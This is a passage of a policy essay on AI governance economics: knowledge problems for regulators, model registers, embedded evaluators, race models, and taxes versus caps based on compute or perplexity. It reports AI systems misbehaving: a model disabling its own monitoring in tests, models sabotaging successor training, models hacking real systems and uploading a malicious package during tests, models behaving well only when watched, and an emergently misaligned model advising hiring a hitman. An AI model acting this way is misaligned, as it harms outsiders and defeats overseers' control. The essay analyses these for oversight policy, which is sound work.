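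The simulated planner received the full table of what each industry needs from the others, along with figures representing hidden local knowledge. It therefore started with much of what Hayek thought a planner could not obtain, which matters most for his argument. The simulation included innovation only as a penalty in the score, and nobody in it could invent anything.

The simulation supports Lange's claim about computing power. The program did its basic calculations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. But the simulation doesn't show how a planner would get honest, up-to-date figures for those calculations.

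### Where the knowledge about AI safety is

Much of what a planner would need to know to steer AI development concerns what happens inside a handful of companies:

| What the planner would need to know | Who knows it now |
|---|---|
| How much computing power and which data went into a model | Its developer |
| Which safety tests the developer ran, and the results | Its developer |
| How the developer uses and monitors models before release | Its developer |
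| What people ask a model to do | Mostly its developer, from records of use |
| What happens when people act on its answers | Users and those around them, each knowing a little |
| How much risk people would accept for the benefits | The public, each person for themselves |
| Why a model behaves as it does | Nobody, except in part |
| What abilities a much larger model would have | Nobody |
| How likely a catastrophe is | Nobody |

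The knowledge in the first three rows is unusually concentrated. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) contrasts AI with cars and medical devices, which regulators can buy, take apart and test using published science. To get a patent, inventors of many earlier technologies also had to disclose how their inventions worked. Frontier AI developers keep their methods as trade secrets, and university researchers cannot afford to build models as large as theirs.

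AI developers have already gathered some knowledge about users in one place. Hadfield notes that understanding how a model behaves in practice requires data from millions of real conversations, which its developer has but outside researchers lack. In Hayek's day, such knowledge would have stayed with shopkeepers and their customers. But the developer's record usually ends with the conversation. If a doctor follows a model's bad advice, the hospital may find out without the developer hearing of it.

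Hayek's argument still applies well to harms that depend on local circumstances. People who work in a hospital know which mistakes its staff will catch and which they will miss, and this can vary by ward. A central rule for how every hospital uses AI would ignore much of that knowledge. The danger that a model could help someone build a biological weapon depends far less on local circumstances, so a central limit on it would ignore less local knowledge.

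The last three rows are a problem for everyone. Hadfield describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of insecure computer code. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but it also advised a user who was unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. Hadfield writes that nobody knows why. Experts also disagree about the larger danger. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest prize for work on the foundations of modern AI. Bengio and Hinton believe AI threatens human survival, while LeCun considers the idea ridiculous.

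### A register of frontier models

A government could start by requiring developers to disclose what they already know. Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national register of frontier models in 2023. A developer offering such a model in the country would have to report the computing power and data it used, the sources of the data, the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), its safety tests, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The developer could face penalties for fraud or omissions, but the model would not have to pass any test. The government would keep the information confidential.

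A register could reveal patterns that no single developer can see, because developers hide details of their test failures from one another. Suppose five developers each run 1,000 tests, and each finds one case in which a model tries to switch off its own monitoring. Each might dismiss this as a fluke. An official who reads all five reports would see the same fault in models built by different teams, and would have good reason to ask for more tests.

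Business customers would help enforce the system. They would have to check that a model was registered before using it, just as employers check that a new hire may legally work in the country. If a serious danger emerged, the government could suspend a model's registration, and customers would have to stop using it. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". It might require software that checks the register each time a customer uses the model.

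The off-switch works through customers, so it would do little about a model that a developer uses only for its own research. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise from such internal use, for example if a model sabotages the training of its successor. The register might also miss smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. The first proposed threshold was just above the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's largest model at the time, though Hadfield expected governments to revise it.

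Registration also relies on developers to describe their own practices. A company may report that its staff investigate every warning from its monitoring system without mentioning, or even realising, that tired employees close most of the overnight warnings unread. Somebody has to be on site to learn about such procedures and habits, and Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on them as on the model itself.

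### Evaluators in the building

Outsiders have recently begun to work inside two frontier developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it wants evaluators to see the evidence, understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and publish their conclusions.

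Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to remove sensitive details from their reports but cannot veto the conclusions.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company. The team will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, whether training rewards such behaviour, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Agreed rules limit what the team may see, but it has the right to explain those limits publicly, so readers can at least tell whether it found no problem or had no chance to look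 for one. OpenAI has also set procedures for talking to employees, declaring conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publishing results.

METR has already published one assessment based on this sort of access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees a little over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data on tests, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free, and did so mostly to analyse data. This fits Goldfarb's point that AI can help a small group do work that once required a large organisation.

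METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple had been 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up, and said this guess was also substantially uncertain.

The critic Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was too small for the job and too close to Anthropic, since some of its staff have friends at AI companies and its office hosts some of those companies' employees. METR itself discloses these ties. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR. That objection is hard to answer while access is voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a legal right of access to a developer's records and staff, which the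 developer could not withdraw after a bad report.

### Secret, unspoken or unknown

A planner may lack knowledge because its holders keep it secret, because they cannot put it into words, or because nobody has it yet. A law can force companies to disclose secrets. When the holders cannot put their knowledge into words, the planner needs people who work alongside them, or should leave the decision to them. Knowledge that nobody has yet can come only from research.

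Secrecy is part of the problem at present. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put its central estimate just below two, but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. The public statement was consistent with this, but it hid how close the company was to a factor of 2 and how unsure it was of being below it.

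Developers will share secrets with a body they trust not to pass them on. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and published only what the companies approved, so the information reached one place without reaching competitors. A government register could collect such information in confidence from every developer, including those that would rather not take part, but it would also be a tempting target for thieves.

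Tacit knowledge seems to be a smaller but real obstacle. In a 2025 review of Anthropic's work, METR relied on interviews with key employees as well as internal documents and written answers, presumably because documents are incomplete. Evaluators also need experience to interpret what they see, and many governments would struggle to hire people who have it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

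Still, METR's small team formed a view of Anthropic's progress within a few months, so outsiders apparently don't need years in the company to learn the important facts. This is a single case. The company cooperated, the evaluators were already experts, and they studied how fast AI was advancing more than how safe it was. But it suggests that a planner with a legal right of access and enough skilled staff could bring together much of the developers' knowledge.

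The knowledge would also have to be recent. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic's models improved twice as fast during the eleven-week assessment as they had before. Hayek's warning that local knowledge quickly goes stale applies here even though the knowledge is in one company. This is a reason to prefer evaluators who stay in place over inspectors who visit once a year.

Ignorance is the hardest of the three to overcome. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had asked it to withhold was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. Access to the confidential evidence left METR as uncertain as the company. Publishing the evidence might have helped other researchers interpret it, but would not have settled the matter by itself.

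This uncertainty supports Hayek's case for letting several teams try different methods. It also supports the case for limiting what any team may do before it knows the danger. A planner could do both by setting a common limit and leaving the methods to the teams.

A planner should not, though, mistake disclosure for knowledge. METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic had used a staff survey to help judge the risk from its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because there were problems with its sample size and the framing of its questions, and because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A law could have forced Anthropic to give the results to a regulator, but the regulator would have learned little more about the risk than Anthropic already knew.

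## Whether competition makes AI safer

Several teams trying different methods may learn more about safety than a single team would. But a developer may also be able to get ahead of its rivals by testing less. James Miller, the economist who would allow AI companies to agree to slow down, expects competition to make AI more dangerous. The effect of competition depends on what a developer gains by hurrying and what it would lose in a disaster.

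### A race between two developers

Suppose two equally able developers race for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or to rush. The winner's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the winner was careful, and a 10 per cent chance if it rushed. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A developer that rushes against a careful rival wins 90 per cent of the time. If the winner's model causes a disaster, the winner still keeps the prize, but each developer loses L.

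When only one developer rushes, the chance of disaster is 0.9 × 10 per cent plus 0.1 × 1 per cent, or 9.1 per cent. A developer can therefore expect:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 − 0.01L | 10 − 0.091L |
| Developer rushes | 90 − 0.091L | 50 − 0.10L |

Rushing against a careful rival brings in 40 more and adds 0.081L to the expected loss, so it is worthwhile if L is below 40/0.081, or about 494. Rushing against a rival that also rushes brings in the same extra 40 but adds only 0.009L, because the rival would probably have won with a risky model anyway. It is then worthwhile if L is below about 4,444.

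If L is below 494, a developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. With an L of 300, each developer's expected payoff is 47 if both are careful but only 20 if both rush. A developer that rushes against a careful rival expects 62.7, so it would rush even if it were sure its rival would be careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and solving it takes enforcement. An expected fine of more than 15.7 for rushing would keep both developers careful as long as each thought the other would be careful too. An expected fine of more than 37.3 would keep them careful even if each thought the other would rush.

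If L is between 494 and 4,444, each developer does best by matching its rival, so the outcome is stable whether both are careful or both rush. With an L of 1,000, two careful developers expect to gain 40 each, while two that rush expect to lose 50 each. A developer that stopped rushing on its own would expect to lose 81. Assurance that the rival will be careful may be enough here, because a developer will be careful if it thinks there is at least a 43 per cent chance that its rival will be. With an L of 600, it would have to be about 80 per cent sure. If L is above 4,444, being careful is best whatever the rival does.

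Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have signed a statement that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any developer from slowing down alone. This would be true whether developers needed a law with penalties or only good evidence about one another, so the statement does not show which they need.

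The answer depends partly on what executives count as a loss. A company can't lose more money than it has, so L can exceed 494 in money alone only if the company is already worth about five times the prize. That seems unlikely when the prize is leadership in transformative AI. L could be much larger for executives who also count their own lives and other people's.

### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of a race to build AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if they think a rival's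 success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
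|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams learn when taking a risk would help them. A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting safety. When every team's capability is public, the leader has to stay ahead of a second team that might drop all precautions. If e is 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

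Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a speed g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop AI, and there is no risk unless a firm's AI gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is to race ahead:

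| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

This is the same pattern as in the two-developer example, and it also shows how safety research could help firms restrain themselves. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the hazard is constant at 0.45. If g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If g is 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and constant racing is no longer stable. But if AI is already far ahead of safety knowledge, the leading firm may keep racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

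Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information from Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model teams use information only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use it to punish a rival for speeding up. If firms can hide new models for a while, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival responds. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* adds that states may discover they are far apart and compete less. An outside evaluator might provide some of the benefit by confirming that a developer has kept to a common pace without revealing how close its rivals are.

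Later work mostly agrees that more competitors make the race riskier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once there are enough firms, they race even though they expect building the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that quit would suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. This may be why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. Giving each firm more resources can make AI safer when there are few firms, but makes it more dangerous when there are many.

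*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how competition affects the risk of catastrophe in the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. With two competitors the risk is 53 per cent, and with four or five it is 81 per cent.

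Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the reward for arriving early so that the model would produce that speed. The figures are therefore not evidence of how fast real developers are racing. The model is more useful for showing how developers might respond to better safety research. If such research became a quarter more productive and nobody changed pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But developers would race faster in response, so the risk would fall only to 66 per cent. For a similar reason, Gan expects the race not to slow under the White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

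Models differ on whether one developer's restraint would slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow only partway, or even speed up if the prize is small enough, so one firm's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every firm.

Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that decide whether to release a product now or test it first, and can withdraw it if it proves unsafe. When being first brings a large advantage, both may release too early. But if their products are similar and private tests reveal little, each may wait to see whether the other's product proves safe, and both can end up releasing later than they would if they were maximising their joint profits. This is less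 reassuring when the danger is a catastrophe, because the model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm.

All these models assume that companies calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead tested people, by having 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

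The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Players made unsafe choices about as often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent as at 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later analysis, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high after their opponent had made one. Players also took more risks when they were behind, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experiment suggests that evidence of a rival's caution could matter, but the players risked only their own winnings, not other people's safety.

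### Where a crash is easy to see

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) makes its best case for competition with the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. The Comet's sales never recovered after several crashes, and other manufacturers learned from the crashes and built much safer jets. Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on AI, concludes that markets supply safety well when a danger harms the customer quickly and visibly.

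Driverless taxis come close to meeting these conditions. A crash soon becomes public, and everyone can tell whose car it was. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company gives more than half a million rides a week, so it would lose a lot of business if it became known for dangerous driving.

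Regulators also played a part. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, so these events would not have appeared in its injury figures. The company then went further than California's order and paused driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

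Waymo's record shows that a company can sell a product that is much safer than what it replaces. It doesn't show how much of that safety came from competition, since Waymo could also be sued over any crash and regulators could take its cars off the road. Comparing Waymo with human drivers also doesn't show whether it would have been more or less careful with more rivals.

### What happened at the frontier

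Frontier developers are competing on speed. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, American developers responded with a rapid series of products, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Frequent releases do not prove that companies test less, because each new model may be a smaller change from the last.

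The break-ins of 2026 are more worrying. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was the best known, but between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

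Meta and Google each confirmed a similar incident. CNN reported Meta's in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

Customers could hardly have prevented these incidents by buying from another company, because the victims were outsiders and the incidents happened during testing, not customer use. Anthropic discovered its first break-ins, at three companies, months after they happened, and only because it checked its records after OpenAI's announcement. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification. Still, OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to look for the same fault, the kind of learning that defenders of the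 market expect.

On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Competition had evidently not forced either company to release these models, but it may have encouraged both to build them. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

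Developers sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. Besides pausing training after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*). The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company that cared only about speed would not have done this. But OpenAI acted after an embarrassing public failure, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its next model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. Its response is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do about a danger that nobody outside could see.

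### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The most direct evidence of competitive pressure is in developers' own safety policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

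Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

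Some of Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a model as capable as its own, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, again delaying if necessary. It may also pause in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to. These promises therefore don't cover the most dangerous situation, a close race against a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown.

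OpenAI had adopted a similar clause earlier, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which reserved the company's right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so this clause may change.

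In the two-developer example, such promises do little good if L is below 494, because a developer would gain by breaking them. If L is between 494 and 4,444, promises could help both developers stay careful, but only if each can see what the other is doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information. Independent evaluators could help supply it.

The policies show that developers expect competition to limit what they can promise, but they do not show that competition has already made their models less safe. A company that wanted to drop an expensive promise for other reasons could also blame its rivals.

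### What buyers pay for

Buyers reward protection against failures they would notice and suffer themselves. A hospital will pay more for a model that gets doses right, and almost every customer wants a model that follows instructions and keeps files private. Nielsen thinks this is partly why companies have put so much work into training models to be helpful and inoffensive.

Buyers have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a dangerous virus protects everyone, but most customers notice it only when it wrongly blocks a harmless question. They also can't tell how well a developer contains its unreleased models. Competition partly discourages deception. A model that openly ignores instructions will lose customers, but one that behaves well only when people are watching may look as good as an honest one.

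When companies fix a danger that buyers see, they can even create another. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These were safer in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer, and dealing with them took decades and an international agreement. Nielsen fears that something similar could happen with AI, because models that seem safe attract customers, whose money pays for more powerful and possibly more dangerous models.

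It is still unclear how much of the danger from frontier AI comes from competition. The developers whose models broke into other companies are rivals, but they also use similar methods, and a single government laboratory using those methods might have had the same accidents. A better test would compare how carefully one developer works when it is far ahead and when a rival is close behind. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead could provide this comparison, but the leading developers are probably too close together for the promise to apply soon.

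## Whether AI risk can be measured well enough to tax or cap

A government that wants to stop AI developers from rushing can tax the dangerous activity and let each developer decide how much of it is still worthwhile. Or it can cap the activity and let developers find out what the cap costs them. Both policies require a way to measure the risk, which is difficult for AI because nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe directly.

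### When a cap beats a tax

The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes and caps in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A government that knew everything could get the same result either way, since it could set a tax that made companies cut back as much as a cap would. The results differ when it has to set the tax or cap before it knows what cutting back will cost companies.

Suppose a developer wants to use 40 units of computing power to make its models more capable, and the government wants it to use 30. The government expects that giving up the tenth unit will cost the developer 20 and prevent harm worth 20, and that each unit given up will cost 2 more than the one before. It can cap the developer at 30 units or charge a tax of 20 per unit used, which should also reduce its use to 30.

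Computing power then turns out to be worth 2 more per unit than the government expected, or 2 less, with even odds. Under the cap the developer uses 30 units regardless. Under the tax it uses 31 in the first case and 29 in the second. Whether that flexibility helps depends on how quickly the harm per unit changes:

| Under the tax, the developer | Value to the developer, before tax | Harm, if it changes by 1 per unit | Harm, if it changes by 10 per unit |
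|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one unit more | Gains 21 | Adds 20.5 | Adds 25 |
| Uses one unit less | Loses 19 | Prevents 19.5 | Prevents 15 |

When harm changes slowly, the tax beats the cap by 0.5 in both cases. When harm changes quickly, the tax does worse by 4.

Weitzman's formula gives the same figures. The advantage of the tax over the cap is

σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of the unknown part of the developer's marginal cost, which is 4 (a surprise of 2 in either direction, squared). C″ is the slope of marginal cost, which is 2. B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit of restraint, and it is negative because each further unit given up prevents less harm than the one before. With B″ at −1 the formula gives 4 × 1/8, or +0.5, and with B″ at −10 it gives 4 × (−8)/8, or −4. More uncertainty about cost makes the choice of policy matter more but does not change which policy is better.

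A danger threshold, beyond which harm rises sharply, makes B″ steep and so favours a cap.

### What the formula takes for granted

The argument from a threshold works only if the government knows roughly where the threshold is. Suppose crossing it does 1,000 of damage, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 50 units. Each unit in that range then adds 20 of expected harm, no matter how many the developer has already used, so B″ is zero and the tax has an advantage of 1.

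Another assumption has the opposite effect. Weitzman's basic formula treats surprises about cost as unrelated to surprises about harm, but with AI the two probably rise together. A new algorithm makes computing power more valuable to a developer by producing a more capable model, which may also be more dangerous. If each unit does 2 more harm whenever it is worth 2 more to the developer, the extra unit in the table's first row adds 22.5 of harm instead of 20.5, and the tax's advantage of 0.5 becomes a disadvantage of 1.5.

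The formula also assumes that costs and benefits change smoothly near the planned level. But a developer that expects to lose everything by coming second may ignore every increase in the tax until it can no longer pay, and then stop altogether.

The hardest assumption for AI to meet is that the government can measure what causes the harm. The harm comes from what a model can do and how people use it. Computing power, which the example treats as the cause, is only a proxy for these.

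### Counting operations

Computing power is still the usual measure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, like the FRONTIER Act, apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer can estimate how many operations a model will need before training starts, and the count does not depend on anyone's opinion of the model.

Training compute was already an uncertain guide in early 2025. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws based on it assume models improve mainly through larger pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, just as companies were turning to other methods. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that an operation spent on teaching a model to reason probably adds more ability than one spent on pretraining, so two models trained with the same number of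 operations can differ greatly in ability.

When Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation (reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers since June. It expects this change to affect its own models more than most because it thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

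If methods became three times as efficient every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would last about two years before another was needed. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run, even if nothing restricted its research.

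A tax on operations would work no better than a cap. It would charge an inefficient developer more for a weaker model, and it would encourage the search for efficient algorithms, which make the operation count misleading. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and later stages of training use so much of it. The total computing power a company uses for research may therefore be a better measure of its pace than the size of any one training run.

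### Test scores and accidents

Testing what a model can do measures its danger more directly, but the tests are becoming less informative. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how developers used to cite the tests a model failed to show that it was not dangerous. Once a model passes nearly all the tests, the results show only that it is at least that capable.

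An index that combines many tests can extend the scale. One such index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Anthropic's version of it, the company's best public model in November 2026 scored 179.4 and its best internal model 186.3, a gap of 6.9 points. The earlier step from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was 4.7 points. Nobody knows whether the larger step added 1.5 times as much danger as the smaller one or ten times as much. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that every measure of AI ability has this defect. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, a point on an AI index has no fixed meaning.

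Counting accidents avoids that problem, because an accident is already a harm. But accident counts arrive late and vary by chance. A developer that averages four serious incidents a year will have two or fewer in nearly one year out of four, even without improving. Charging for reported incidents would also discourage companies from looking for them. Anthropic, which discovered its first break-ins by checking its own records, would have been fined for reporting them. Insurers face a similar shortage of data when they try to price AI risk.

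### OpenAI's proposal

The common limits that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 are based on a different measure, perplexity. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, and its pretraining loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, is about 0.69.

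Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that nearly everything modern AI can do draws on its ability to predict text, and that developers should use perplexity, a measure of that ability, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, can still register improvement when models approach the maximum score on tests, and can be measured before the later stages of training begin. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's scores lets competitors see how its models compare with theirs.

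Those scores have been falling quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's unreleased November model scored 0.732. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear between roughly 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

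*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of OpenAI's proposal, which bases the limits on "perplexity and other measurements". The passage ties each limit to a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power, but asks for limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call perplexity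 their "closest approximation of model IQ". They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Checking is also complicated because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 25 per cent. One treats the word as a single token and scores 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 50 per cent, and scores 0.69 per token. The lower score makes the second model seem far more advanced, although the predictions are equally good. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach an unadjusted limit first. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. That is probably right, since developers could score whole passages instead of tokens, but they would also have to agree on the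 passages. OpenAI tests its models on its own computer code, which it is unlikely to give to a competitor.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomes work on shared measures and finds pretraining loss useful for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits.

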